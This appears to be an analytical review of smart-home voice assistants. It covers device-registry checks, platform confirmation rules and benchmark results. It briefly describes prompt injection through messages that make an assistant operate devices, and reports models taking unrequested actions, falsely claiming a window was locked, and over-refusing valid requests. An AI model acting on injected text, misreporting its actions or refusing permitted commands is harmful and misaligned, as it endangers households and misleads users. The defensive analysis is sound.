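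Trail's larger tests give little evidence of how often this happens. Masood and colleagues adapted them from HomeBench, a set of mostly explicit requests for 100 simulated homes. They had GPT-5 reword the requests but told it to keep every number, so the assistant rarely has to decide how many degrees "a bit" is.

### Familiar homes and changed ones

The first test set, Trek-Base, has 14,166 requests for the same 100 homes as the training data. Trail got 86.2% right. A generator that writes commands freely, using a Qwen3.5 model of the same size as Trail's, got 89.7% after training on about 22,000 of the adapted requests.

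Trek-Robust then changes the home, its description or the request. On its roughly 2,000 requests, Trail scored 85.3%, while the generator fell to 69.8%. Trail's lead depends heavily on what changed.

| What changed | Trail | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| The current setting determines whether a stated change stays in range | 99.5% | 47.0% |
| The description hides the needed operation or marks it as unknown | 88.5% | 24.5% |
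| Commands follow the format of another platform | 91.5% | 60.0% |
| The device lacks the requested operation or has a new one | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| The home is new, with unfamiliar rooms and types of device | 68.5% | 67.0% |
| The home has many more operations | 90.5% | 95.0% |

The first three rows account for almost all of the difference between the two overall scores. In the first row, Trail does well because ordinary software does the arithmetic and checks the range. A generator could use the same software. The third row matters to a developer who wants one model to work on several platforms, but a household doesn't usually change its command format. In a completely new home, Trail's lead is 1.5 points, or about three of 200 requests.

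Masood and colleagues also trained a version of Trail on 80 of the 100 homes and tested it on the other 20. It got 86.0% right, almost the same as the version trained on all 100. This suggests Trail doesn't memorize individual homes. But the 20 homes had the same kinds of rooms and devices as the other 80, and the same version scored only 69.5% in homes with unfamiliar ones. Trail can offer a new device as a valid choice without retraining, but the model still has to infer when someone might want it.

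### Commands that state only a goal

GPT-5 reworded the requests to name less and less of what the user wanted. In the table, VCU-LLM is a smaller trained model that also looks up similar past requests and uses a hand-written list of verbs.

| Wording | Example | Trail | Generator | VCU-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Set the brightness of the light in the kitchen to 20" | 99.4% | 99.8% | 95.9% |
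| Explicit but conversational | "Can you set the kitchen light to 20?" | 88.5% | 91.3% | 84.3% |
| Device implied | "Make the kitchen pretty dim, around 20" | 81.7% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Goal only | "It is too bright in the kitchen" | 70.3% | 77.1% | 79.5% |

Trail is almost perfect when the user names everything, but it gets nearly three in ten requests wrong when they state only a goal. VCU-LLM does best on such requests and worst in the unfamiliar homes of Trek-Robust, where it scores only 11.5%. Restricting the assistant to valid actions evidently doesn't help it work out what a vague command leaves unsaid.

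The goal-only scores are hard to interpret, however, because the researchers kept the reference answers from the original requests. For example, the instructions to GPT-5 reword "Turn off the light in the kitchen" as "It is too bright in the kitchen". An assistant that dims the light gets no credit, although many people would prefer that. Some of Trail's errors may therefore be reasonable actions. The generator may also have benefited from learning during training which of several reasonable actions the dataset counts as correct.

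Refusals also strongly affect the overall scores. Before the researchers removed faulty examples, about 43% of the requests in Trek-Base were single commands for a device or feature that the home didn't have. People presumably make such requests less often in their own homes, so an assistant that is good at refusing will look better in this test than it would in daily use.

### Names and preferences the user has stated

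A valid choice also depends on knowing what the household calls its devices. Trail can store "the front light" as a name for the hallway light, or 40% as the preferred reading brightness for the bedroom light. The decision model chooses what to save from words the user has said, and Trail links each entry to a device in the registry. If the user later says "turn on the front light", the saved name identifies the device, so Trail only needs to choose an operation. A value the user states always overrides a saved preference.

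The test for this, Trek-Memory, has 100 conversations with a median length of 182 turns. On requests that depended on earlier turns, Trail got 75.6% right with its memory and 27.7% without it. The generator scored 42.5% with the whole conversation in its prompt. A short record of names and settings seems easier to use than a long transcript.

But the imaginary users stated their preferences outright, as in "My usual brightness for the balcony light is 30%". AdaHome tries to learn what someone means by "cozy" from her corrections, but Trail would not learn this way. Unlike AdaHome, Trail stores each resident's entries separately, although the test had only one user per home. Trail also checks whether the user has permission for an action before carrying it out.

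Trail is fast despite making several decisions per request. On a workstation graphics card, which few households own, its median response time with memory was 0.215 seconds, compared with 0.727 seconds for the generator.

### Checking commands after the model has written them

An assistant can keep a general language model and check the commands it writes. *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage system called DS-IA. In the first stage, a language model compares the request with the current description of the home and classifies it as valid, invalid or mixed. DS-IA rejects invalid requests immediately. In the second stage, the model writes commands for the remaining requests, and ordinary software checks whether each room exists, whether the device is in it and whether the device supports the operation.

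Suppose someone asks DS-IA to lock the front door, switch on a reading lamp in the bedroom and run the kitchen dehumidifier at 50%, but the home has no dehumidifier. DS-IA turns on the lamp, locks the door and reports that it could not find the dehumidifier. Because it checks each action separately, the impossible one doesn't block the other two.

Jin and colleagues tested DS-IA on HomeBench with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On its own, the model refused 14.07% of single requests for things the home didn't have. With DS-IA, it refused 87.04%, but its success on valid single requests fell from 66.96% to 50.40%. If every mistake counts the same, DS-IA handles more single requests correctly only when more than about 18.5% of them are impossible. A household that rarely asks for missing devices would get fewer correct responses with DS-IA, though also fewer unexpected actions.

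The rule check probably did not cause this loss. The correct answer to a valid request is always in the registry, so an accurate check would let it through. The first stage is a more likely cause, because it can wrongly classify a valid request as impossible or pass misleading notes to the second. When Jin and colleagues removed the first stage in a test on 1,000 requests, DS-IA still refused 83.29% of the impossible single requests, compared with 88.69% for the full system. The first stage also nearly doubled the number of tokens the system processed, although they point out that reading tokens is much cheaper than writing them.

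Still, some mistakes can be caught only by comparing the action with the user's words. In one test, the user wanted the store-room dehumidifier set to zero, but the home had no such device. SAGE, the tool-using system described earlier, lowered the setting on the study's dehumidifier instead. That device existed and supported the operation, so a rule check would have approved the action. DS-IA's first stage detected that the store room had no dehumidifier and rejected the command.

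The two research teams also disagree about what an assistant should do when a request fits more than one device. Masood and colleagues count "turn off the light" as too ambiguous to carry out in a home with two lights, even though the description they gave the Qwen2.5 models showed that only the balcony light was on. All three models "turned off" the living-room light, which was already off. Jin and colleagues would have the assistant take into account which devices are already on. In their example, if someone says "turn on the lamp" when one bedroom lamp is on and the other is off, the assistant should switch on the one that is off without asking. If both are off, it should ask.

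This approach spares the user a needless question, but it relies on a correct record of the home's state. If the registry still shows a lamp as on after someone has switched it off at the wall, the assistant will choose the other one without asking.

### Rules written for each device

Besides listing a device's operations, a registry can define which combinations of mode and settings are valid. In *Thoughtful Things*, King, Yu and colleagues (2024) write a formal model of each device that specifies its modes, the settings that matter in each mode and their permitted ranges. Their thermostat can heat, cool, run the fan or turn off. It has a target temperature only when heating or cooling, so a command to run the fan at a target of 72 °F is invalid, even though 72 °F is within the permitted range.

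The model also separates settings, which an assistant may change, from sensor readings, which it may not. A language model given a room temperature of 55 °F and the comment "it's freezing" might otherwise try to change the 55 to 70. Instead, it has to set a new target temperature and wait for the heating to warm the room.

King and colleagues used the same device models to create training data without collecting any requests. Software generated 200 random valid states for each device, and the researchers used GPT-4 to generate, for each state, a situation in which someone would want it and a remark that person might make. They then trained language models with 2 to 2.7 billion parameters on these pairs and ran them on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The models were highly accurate at setting and explaining simple states such as on and off, but less accurate with colors. They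 were also slow, and the fastest thermostat version took almost ten seconds on average to produce an action. These are early results, and small models have improved since.

If the language model proposes an invalid action, the device stays as it was and the software records an error. This is safe, but the user hears nothing and can't tell whether the assistant misheard her, misunderstood her or couldn't carry out the command.

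*Speaking to the Edge* (Hewitt, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, puts a similar check between a language model and a whole home. A file lists every device with its attributes and permitted values. In the example file, the heating accepts 14 to 35 °C in steps of half a degree, and the front door can be locked or unlocked. A short program, which Hewitt calls the gatekeeper, rejects any change the file doesn't allow. It checks each change to a device separately, so a command for a valid speaker volume and a nonexistent music service would change only the volume.

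Hewitt describes this as a guarantee that no unsafe command will run. The guarantee depends on what the file permits, and the file allows 35 °C as a response to "I'm cold" and always allows the door to be "unlocked". Before adding the gatekeeper, Hewitt tried fanciful requests on three language models. When told to prepare for the AI apocalypse, one model locked the front door and set the garage door to "unlocked", with the explanation that this would provide an escape route. The garage may have been unlocked already, but if the file permits both positions, as the example does for the front door, the gatekeeper would approve the command either way.

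A household could write stricter rules. If the file gives 24 °C as the highest temperature, the assistant can't overheat the room by misunderstanding a command. If it lists only "locked" for the front door, the assistant can lock it at night but can't unlock it. The assistant will also refuse people who really do want 25 °C or the door unlocked, because the rules block those actions whether someone requested them or the model made a mistake.

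The gatekeeper also can't supply a good plan when the model fails to produce one. Hewitt tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 commands about moods, feelings and preferences. She rated 67.5% of the responses as fully relevant and 30% as irrelevant, invalid or refusals. The gatekeeper could block the invalid responses, but users still wouldn't get what they wanted.

Blocking an action can also leave the assistant's reply false. In another of Hewitt's tests, a user asked to lock a window that could only open or close. The model output "locked" as the window's new state, and its reply stated that the bedroom window had been locked. A gatekeeper would reject the new state, but unless the assistant also replaces the model's reply, the user may believe that the window is locked. DS-IA avoids this by composing its reply from the results of the check.

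### What Home Assistant lets the model reach

Home Assistant lets users choose which devices the language model can access. If the lock isn't among them, the model can't unlock the door, however it interprets "let me in." The setting applies to the whole device, so it can't allow locking while blocking unlocking.

Home Assistant's developers argue that a model, especially a small one, would be more likely to get confused and misuse an interface larger than the one described earlier. They therefore planned to offer several narrow interfaces and give each model access to only one at a time.

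Users can also extend what the model can do by exposing scripts, which are sequences of actions they have written themselves. According to Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents*, each script becomes a tool that the model can call, and the model uses the script's description to decide when to call it. A "cozy" script could dim the lamp to 20% and set the heating to 22 °C. The model would then only have to recognize that someone wants a cozy room, and could not choose the wrong brightness or temperature. But a script can contain many actions, so a mistaken call may have more effects than a mistaken command to a lamp.

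If the user selects "prefer handling commands locally", the platform's older string-matching engine tries each command first, and only those it can't answer go to the language model. Home Assistant's *Create a personality with AI* recommends this setting for speed. It also means that "turn on the kitchen light" gets the same response every time. A command like "I'm cold" usually matches nothing, so the language model receives mainly the commands that are hardest to interpret.

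The order may change during a conversation. In the forum post *“Prefer handling commands locally” during continued conversation*, a user reports that once the language model has started a dialogue, later commands go straight to it, even if the matching engine could handle them. The user's model had no access to the home's devices, so it couldn't carry out those commands.

In the forum thread *Voice Chapter 8*, another user describes a valid action that nobody wanted. The user had connected a small Llama model as a fallback and exposed no more than 20 devices to it. When told to pause, the model paused the music and also switched all the lamps in the room. At other times, it refused to turn a device on or off because the user hadn't said which area it was in.

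## Requiring confirmation according to possible harm

A check against the device registry treats a lamp and a front-door lock alike, because both are real devices with valid operations. The fifth view is that an assistant should require stronger confirmation when a mistake could do more harm. It might turn on a lamp immediately, wait for a "yes" before starting the washing machine, and ask for a PIN before unlocking the door.

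Horvitz's thresholds also rise with the harm a mistake could do, but they still let the assistant act if it is confident enough. In the earlier example, a model with a confidence score of 99.9% would unlock the door, even if that score was too high. On the fifth view, the possible harm determines whether the assistant must ask for confirmation, so overconfidence can't remove that requirement.

An assistant will make some mistakes even when its confidence is well founded. If a household gives 20 commands a day and the assistant gets 99.9% of them right, it still makes about seven mistakes a year. These hardly matter if they only affect lamps, but even one might matter if it unlocks a door. The model's confidence also measures only how likely it is to have identified what the speaker wants. If a burglar calls "unlock the front door" through an open window, the assistant can interpret the command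 with almost complete confidence, but it should still leave the door locked.

In the notation used earlier, *f* chooses the actions. A separate rule, *g*(*a*, *S*, *w*), then determines whether the assistant carries out each action, asks for a yes or no, asks for proof of identity, or refuses. The rule's inputs include *w*, the person or source behind the request, but not the probability *p*.

A yes-or-no confirmation and a PIN protect against different problems. If the assistant asks "Shall I unlock the front door?", the owner can say that she meant the garage, but a burglar can say yes. A PIN keeps out a burglar who doesn't know it, but it won't necessarily catch a misunderstanding, because the owner may recite the number without noticing which door the assistant named.

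### Ranking actions by what could go wrong

A designer can decide how much approval an action needs by considering whether it is reversible, whether it could injure anyone, how much money it could cost, what it could reveal, and whom else it affects. The table applies these tests to some possible mistakes. The checks in the last column are suggestions, not any platform's rules.

| Mistake | Possible harm | Can someone undo it? | Suitable check |
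|---|---|---|---|
| Turning on a lamp | Wakes someone | Almost at once | None |
| Raising the heating by 2 °C | Makes others uncomfortable and costs a little | Within an hour or so | None, but say what changed |
| Heating an empty house for a week | A large bill | The heating stops, but the money is gone | Yes or no |
| Opening the bedroom blinds after dark | People outside can see in | Not what they have already seen | Yes or no |
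| Turning off a freezer | Spoiled food | Only if someone notices in time | Yes or no, naming the freezer |
| Unlocking the front door | Lets in an intruder | Only if nobody has entered | Proof of identity |
| Turning off medical equipment | Injury or death | Perhaps not | No voice control |

Resetting a device doesn't always undo the effects of a command. Relocking a door takes a second, but that doesn't help if someone has already come in. Opposite operations on the same device can also need different checks. Unlocking a door is usually riskier for the home than locking it, so it needs a different check.

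These tests can also conflict. Turning up the heating is cheap, safe and reversible, but it affects everyone in the room, and the residents may already disagree about the temperature. Asking everyone's permission for each change would be impractical. The assistant can instead announce the change, so that anyone who dislikes it knows what happened.

### What the platforms require

Large platforms already ask for extra approval before some actions. Google's *Secondary User Verification*, an undated page for companies that connect their products to Google Assistant, describes two kinds of challenge: a yes-or-no acknowledgement and a PIN. Google advises against using the acknowledgement for security devices.

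The Assistant sends a user's command to the device maker's service. If the service requires a challenge, the Assistant asks the user for an acknowledgement or a PIN and resends the command with the answer. The service checks the answer before operating the device. Because the check applies to the chosen action, the same PIN rule can cover "let me in" and "unlock the front door".

To have a product certified, its maker must require a PIN for unlocking a lock, disarming an alarm, or switching a camera on or off. A PIN is also required for opening a door, garage, gate or window, and for restarting or updating a router. The rule for doors and windows applies to the whole opening-and-closing function so, read literally, it requires a PIN for closing a garage as well as opening one.

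The acknowledgement can also show details that a user left out. In one of Google's examples, a user asks to set the air conditioner to heat, and the Assistant asks whether she is sure she wants it at 28 degrees. She never mentioned 28, so the question lets her stop a setting she might not want. From a plain "Are you sure?", she would learn only that something needed approval.

Amazon leaves some risky actions switched off until the user enables them. According to Amazon's documentation for locks, last modified September 30, 2026, Alexa cannot unlock a door until the user turns on unlocking in the Alexa app. When this feature launched, Consumer Reports found that users had to re-enter their Amazon password and set up a PIN to enable it. They then had to say the PIN each time they unlocked a door, and three failed attempts disabled the feature. *Why can't I use the Alexa app to unlock the garage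 door*, an undated page from the device maker Meross, gives similar rules for garage doors, with a four-digit code.

Voice control of alarms is also optional. According to Amazon's documentation for security panels, last modified on October 4, 2026, Alexa asks for a voice code or an existing PIN each time someone tries to disarm the system. If an open window prevents the alarm from being set, Alexa can offer to ignore that window. Someone half asleep who says "yes" could then leave the window unguarded while the alarm is on, so Alexa's question needs to name the window.

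Apple's *Control your home with Siri*, also undated, explains that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, can't control some accessories while the user's device is locked. The user has to unlock the device before Siri will unlock a door. In the forum post *Unlocking Schlage Encode door with Apple HomePod mini* (2025), a user expected the HomePod speaker they had bought to avoid this step, but Siri still told them to unlock their iPhone.

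Some manufacturers block risky voice commands entirely instead of asking for confirmation. SimpliSafe's *Can I use Amazon Alexa or Google Assistant to communicate* explains that voice commands can lock the company's smart lock but not unlock it.

| Spoken request | Platform | Check | Date of the rule's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | Google | PIN | Undated |
| Unlock a door | Amazon | Off until enabled, then a PIN each time | September 30, 2026, for the default; the feature's launch for the PIN |
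| Unlock a door | Apple | The user first unlocks a phone or other device | Undated |
| Open a garage door | Google | PIN | Undated |
| Open a garage door | Amazon | Off until enabled, then a four-digit code each time | Undated |
| Disarm an alarm | Google | PIN | Undated |
| Disarm an alarm | Amazon | Off until enabled, then a code or PIN each time | October 4, 2026 |
| Switch a camera on or off | Google | PIN | Undated |
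| Change a camera's home or away mode | Amazon | PIN | October 4, 2026 |
| Set an air conditioner's temperature in Japan | Google | Yes or no | Undated |
| Operate any device through a language model | Home Assistant | Works only if the user has exposed the device | 2024 |

The three large companies agree that a spoken request alone should not open a locked door. None of their rules in the table depends on how confident the assistant is.

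### Why a list of devices is too coarse

Most of these rules depend on the type of device and the operation, which makes them predictable. But the same operation can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another.

Suppose someone says "I'm cold" and the assistant turns on an electric heater through a smart plug. This may be what she wants if she is in the room and nothing is near the heater, but the same command could start a fire if a curtain is touching the heater and everyone has gone out. The registry may list the heater as an ordinary plug, and it probably doesn't record where the curtain hangs. A safer rule would allow remote control of the heater only when someone is in the room, or not at all.

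"Turn everything off" is risky because the speaker probably means the lights and the television, but the home may also have a freezer or medical equipment on a smart plug. A confirmation rule that considers only the type of action would treat switching off a plug as minor. The household should be able to exclude such plugs from group commands. The assistant can then turn off the lights and television immediately and say what it left on.

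Google's list of devices that need a PIN doesn't include blinds. When someone says "it's dark" at noon, opening the blinds may be better than turning on a lamp. At night, opening them won't brighten the room, and if the light is on while someone is getting dressed, people on the street will be able to see her. An assistant that knows the time can at least ask before opening blinds after dark.

Google lets device makers add a challenge to any type of device. The tutorial in Google's *Enhance and secure your Cloud-to-cloud integrations*, for example, requires a spoken acknowledgement before a washer starts. Device makers can also make the challenge depend on the situation. In Google's example, a request to open a door needs a challenge only if the owner's electronic keyfob is not near the door.

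Such rules work only for circumstances that someone anticipated and the home can detect. A language model might recognize other dangers without a rule for each one.

### Whether models notice danger

*SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell when something in a home is wrong. Half of its 4,400 samples are normal and half contain a problem. Of these samples, 2,000 are snapshots listing the states of 62 devices and sensors at one moment. The other 2,400 are sequences of 20 to 4,732 timed changes, with a short description of the household.

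The problems include gas, smoke and water leaks, doors unlocked while everyone is out, faulty sensors, and heating that conflicts with an open window. In one snapshot, the living-room air conditioner is cooling while the heater is running. In one sequence, the kitchen faucet comes on at 7:15, someone apparently leaves at 8:49, and the water is still running at 10:11.

The normal samples came from recordings of real homes and from GPT-5. The researchers made the abnormal ones by editing normal samples, for instance by switching on a heater and an air conditioner at the same time. They used GPT-5-mini to check the generated sequences, then reviewed 200 themselves and found 197 acceptable.

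The table shows how often some of the models detected a problem and how often they raised a false alarm about a normal sample.

| Model | Problems detected in snapshots | False alarms in snapshots | Problems detected in sequences | False alarms in sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 85.2% | 29.7% | 79.8% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6% | 47.2% | 91.0% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 68.9% | 5.5% | 48.8% | 22.2% |
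| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 41.8% | 59.0% | 40.0% |

Zou and colleagues define the false-alarm rate as the share of alarms that are false, but their figures match the share of normal samples that set off an alarm.

GPT-5 rarely raised false alarms in snapshots, but it missed nearly a third of the problems. Even its low false-alarm rate would be annoying in a real home, where problems are much rarer than in the test. If one snapshot in 100 contained a problem, GPT-5 would raise about eight false alarms for every real problem it detected. Gemini 3 Pro would raise about 35. Sequences were harder, and Gemini 2.5 Pro detected most of the problems in them largely because it flagged nearly everything.

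The models also did poorly at identifying the devices responsible. The researchers divided the number of correctly identified devices by the total number of different devices on the model's list and the correct list combined. For example, a model that lists the heater and a lamp when the correct answer is the heater and the air conditioner scores one-third. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score for snapshots, at 0.491. In a separate sample of 100 abnormal snapshots, GPT-5-mini rated 74% of Gemini 3 Pro's explanations valid.

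With worked examples in the prompt, the models' average F1 score, which penalizes both missed problems and false alarms, rose to 80.8% for snapshots and 71.2% for sequences. These averages come from only 50 samples of each kind.

All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The test also has the models look for problems that already exist, whereas an assistant has to predict, before it acts, whether a command would cause one. None of the listed problems concerns a heater too close to a curtain, which a model can't infer from device states alone.

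Still, the results are a good reason not to let a model decide by itself which actions need approval. A household could set a minimum check for each action and let the model make it stricter but never looser. Unlocking the door would then still require a PIN even if the model missed a danger, though a false alarm would make the user answer an unnecessary question.

### Rules that run again and again

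A standing automation needs approval even when a single run would not. If the assistant misunderstands "I don't want to be cold in the mornings", it may save a rule that heats the living room every day at six. Each run does little harm, but the speaker may be asleep or out when the heating comes on.

Suppose a wrong rule runs *n* times before anyone notices. Using the earlier costs of *e* for an unwanted action and *k* for a question, asking before saving the rule is worthwhile if

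(1 − *p*)*ne* > *k*.

If one unwanted action annoys the user as much as one question, asking about a single action is never worthwhile. But if a mistaken rule would run on 150 winter mornings, the assistant should ask before setting it unless it is more than 99.3% sure it understood. If someone would notice the mistake after 10 mornings, the threshold falls to 90%.

People can already create some of these rules by voice. Apple's undated HomePod guide lists "Turn on the lights at sunset everyday" as a sample request. This request states the trigger and the action, so the assistant has little to guess beyond which lights to turn on. In Apple's Shortcuts app, the user instead chooses the trigger, its options and the accessories step by step. A vague spoken request skips those steps, so the assistant should show the user the parts it filled in before it saves the rule.

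| What to show | Example | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Every day at 6:00 | The speaker gets up later at weekends |
| Device and value | Living-room thermostat to 22 °C | She would be happy with 20 °C |
| Conditions | Even if nobody is home or the window is open | The rule would heat an empty or draughty room |
| End date | None | She was complaining about this week only |
| Conflicting rules | An existing rule lowers the heating at 6:30 | The room would cool again before she got up |
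| Recent history | Would have run seven times last week | She expected it to run only on cold days |

Exact values matter most in the trigger, because a word like "hot" can seem clear until someone has to give a temperature. Showing the rule's activity over the past week could also reveal a poorly chosen sensor. For example, a plan in the Sasha study relied on a sensor in the entryway. Someone who had spent a day reading in the living room would see that the rule had treated the house as empty.

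Showing all this requires a screen. A speaker could read out the trigger, action and end date, then send the rest to a phone. It could also announce the first few runs, when the user is most likely to remember making the request.

For some rules, the user's approval at the time of saving isn't enough. Schlage (2023), a lock maker, says that Alexa routines can include unlocking a door. If the assistant checked the PIN only for direct requests, someone could unlock the door by saying the phrase that starts the routine. The assistant should therefore check the PIN before any unlocking, however it is triggered. Amazon's *Set Up Modes* tells users to set up a separate Alexa access code for each device if their home and away modes include several locks or alarms.

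But asking every time can defeat the purpose of an automation. In *home automation not working as it should*, a post on Apple's forum, a user complains that their phone asks for confirmation each time it runs a rule to open the garage on arrival, when they could just use the phone to open the garage themselves. Without that confirmation, an error in the phone's location could open the garage while nobody was there. The keyfob in Google's example would give better evidence of the owner's arrival without requiring confirmation.

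### Whose words count as a command

An assistant may hear a child, a visitor or a television as clearly as it hears the owner. In *Nabu Casa Alexa secure entities*, a thread on Home Assistant's forum, one user worries that someone could shout through the letterbox and have Alexa open the garage. iDownloadBlog's *Unlocking HomeKit security accessories via Siri on HomePod requires iOS device authentication* gives a similar reason for Apple's authentication rule. The HomePod could not tell voices apart at the time, so a thief at the window might otherwise have asked it to unlock the door.

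A home could give different people different permissions. A visitor needs to be able to turn on the bathroom light, and the household may let a child choose the color of a bedroom lamp but not start the oven. Permission checks like Trail's work only if the assistant knows who is speaking.

The HomePod can learn to recognize different people, and Apple's *Set up voice recognition and Personal Requests* explains how each member of a household turns this on. Recognition is never certain, so an assistant can require more certainty for some actions than for others. According to Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles*, a user who wants to unlock a car through Alexa needs either the manufacturer's PIN or a high enough authentication confidence level, which setting up a voice ID can help her reach.

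A home assistant could accept an uncertain voice match to turn on a lamp but not to open a lock. If it doesn't recognize the speaker at all, it should still allow ordinary actions so that guests can use the lights. Speech from a television broadcast is harder to handle, because the assistant shouldn't respond to it even by turning on a lamp. But the same limits would at least stop the broadcast from opening the garage.

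Text that an assistant reads can also cause unwanted actions. An assistant that summarizes messages passes their contents to a language model, which may treat part of the text as an instruction. In 2025, researchers used instructions in text to make an assistant operate home devices. Recognizing the owner's voice doesn't prevent this, because the owner did ask for the summary.

The strictest solution lets such text inform the assistant but never start a device action. A less strict one has the assistant ask first and name the source, as in "A message says to open the blinds. Do you want me to?" The reply must come from a person after the question, since the text could contain the word "yes". A PIN gives stronger protection as long as it isn't stored where the model can read it.

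### When the check causes trouble

Approving requests by habit becomes more dangerous when the assistant asks the same kind of question before minor and serious actions. In an example from Google's documentation, the Assistant asks "Are you sure?" before dimming a light. Someone who heard this every evening would probably start saying yes automatically, and might do the same when the assistant asked about the freezer. Ranking actions by harm helps only if most everyday actions need no approval.

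A PIN is harder to give by habit, but anyone nearby can hear it. Someone guessing a four-digit code at random has a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting it right in three attempts, while a visitor who has overheard the code needs only one attempt. Schlage recommends changing the PIN regularly, and according to Abode, which sells home alarms, Amazon recommends changing it every 90 days. The owner must then remember a new number four times a year and may choose an easy one. Unlocking a phone avoids saying a code aloud, but is inconvenient for someone carrying shopping.

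These checks can be hardest on people who depend on voice control. A person who can't easily hold a phone or reach the door gains little from SimpliSafe's alternatives, which are the app, a keypad or opening the door by hand. Someone whose speech the assistant often mishears, or who has trouble remembering a PIN, could lose voice unlocking after three failed attempts.

Failing to act can also do harm. In *Must unlock iPhone for HomeKit to turn on a light* (2026), an Apple user reports that Siri had started requiring an unlocked iPhone before turning on a light. For most people this is only a nuisance, but someone who gets up at night and can't see the floor may fall. A locked door could keep out a carer or an ambulance crew. A household should weigh the harm of a delay against that of a mistake, and may reasonably choose a weaker check for someone who needs help quickly. A keyfob would let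 that person open the door without saying a code or touching a phone, although anyone who picked it up could do the same.

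## How often assistants guess wrong in tests

The number of checks a household needs depends on how often the assistant guesses wrong and whether it can tell when a guess is weak. Four sets of tests from 2025 and 2026 give figures for both. They all use simulated homes, so a program can inspect the devices after each request and compare their states with a stored answer.

### What each test counts as correct

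For *HomeBench*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) built the 100 virtual homes that the developers of Trail and DS-IA later used. Each home has at least 47 devices. Li's team generated device commands and had GPT-3.5 reword them as requests. Of the 17,366 test requests, 39% are single commands for a device or function the home doesn't have, and another 23% mix possible and impossible commands. The model receives the state and permitted operations of every device. It must output the correct operations, or "error_input" for anything impossible, and one wrong operation fails the whole request.

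In HomeBench, devices change instantly, but *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also simulates gradual effects, such as a room cooling after the air conditioner comes on. Its 600 episodes cover questions about the home, indirect requests, explicit commands and three kinds of scheduling, and in half of them the request can't be met. When someone says "It feels too sticky here in the living room", the model passes if the humidity starts to fall, whichever device it used. To rule out lucky guesses, the test also requires the model to have looked up what the room contains.

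*SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, has 1,100 tasks in homes of three sizes. It contains the most direct test of vague commands, with 150 complaints ("the dining room feels like a steamer"), broad goals and requests that omit a detail. A simulator checks that the right devices have the right settings and that nothing else has changed. GPT-5 judges the model's clarification questions and its answers to questions about the home.

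*MIST* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 88 hours of synthetic speech across 10,000 conversations instead of typed requests. The simulated users hesitate, correct themselves, ask for things that are already done, and say "the bedroom" in homes with two bedrooms. The model receives the latest request as audio, and the earlier conversation and a description of the home as text. It is scored on the final state of the home and on whether it chose the right kind of reply, such as acting, asking a question or pointing out that the light is already on.

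### Requests the home cannot meet

The table gives HomeBench success rates for five of the 13 models tested, with four worked examples in the prompt. All five models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the figures are outdated, but the differences between the columns are still informative.

| Model | Possible, one device | Impossible, one device | Possible, several devices | Impossible, several devices | Mixed |
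|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 83.77% | 88.36% | 57.51% | 64.04% | 38.49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.48% | 84.18% | 46.19% | 66.27% | 28.28% |
| GPT-4o | 74.25% | 87.10% | 45.71% | 61.86% | 23.35% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.27% | 35.77% | 51.02% | 6.19% | 2.95% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 79.44% | 11.06% | 48.16% | 1.03% | 0.81% |

Gemma 2 was almost as good as o3-mini at operating one device, but it failed on 89% of single impossible requests, compared with 12% for o3-mini. Being good at carrying out commands evidently doesn't make a model good at declining impossible ones. These failure rates are upper limits on how often the models acted anyway, because the scoring also rejects badly formatted answers. About 34% of GPT-4o's errors across all types of request were format errors, such as putting quotation marks around the name of a heating mode.

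The paper's abstract reports that GPT-4o got 0.0% of the impossible requests involving several devices right. That figure comes from prompts without worked examples. With four examples, the model got 61.86% right.

Models score low on mixed requests because these contain about six operations on average, and every one must be right. For o3-mini, the F1 score for individual operations was about 86%. A model that gets each operation right 86% of the time, independently of the others, would get all six right about 40% of the time, which is close to o3-mini's score of 38.49% on mixed requests.

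Refusal scores can also mislead. An assistant that rejected every request would get at least 39% of HomeBench right, more than five of the 13 models achieved even with examples. Li and colleagues found a related effect when they shortened the prompt for a Qwen model to include only the rooms that seemed most relevant. For about 74% of single-device requests, the shortened prompt left out the device state the model needed. The model then did worse on possible requests and better on impossible ones, because it couldn't find the device in either case.

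Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, found a more extreme case in work for Amazon's Alexa group. Pruning removes parts of a model so that it needs less computing power. A Qwen3 model with four billion parameters wrongly refused 7.7% of the possible requests in HomeBench. After the researchers pruned half of it and retrained the rest, it refused 56.2% or 80.8% of them, depending on the pruning method. The version that refused 80.8% also took no action on 99.9% of impossible requests, so it would look nearly perfect if judged on that figure alone.

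Giving an assistant worked examples and a fixed phrase for rejecting requests may also make refusing easier than it is in conversation. In MIST, all three Gemini 2.5 models gave the wrong reply in more than 70% of cases where the user asked for a device or routine that didn't exist. They often tried to carry out the request anyway.

### When the request leaves something out

*SMH-Bench* tested each model in two ways. In one, the model received the whole home state and had to answer in a single attempt. In the other, it started with a list of rooms and devices, queried the home for details and then operated devices one at a time. Each cell below gives the whole-state score first and the query score second.

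| Model | Single commands | Ambiguous requests | Standing automations | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.3% / 94.0% | 72.7% / 92.0% | 70.7% / 64.0% | 83.5% / 85.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7% / 93.3% | 61.3% / 91.3% | 68.7% / 68.7% | 76.7% / 84.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% / 94.0% | 78.0% / 84.7% | 65.3% / 49.3% | 80.9% / 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.3% / 87.3% | 65.3% / 85.3% | 52.0% / 64.0% | 69.5% / 75.5% |
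| Qwen3.5-4B | 68.7% / 69.3% | 44.7% / 72.0% | 24.0% / 21.3% | 45.9% / 56.5% |

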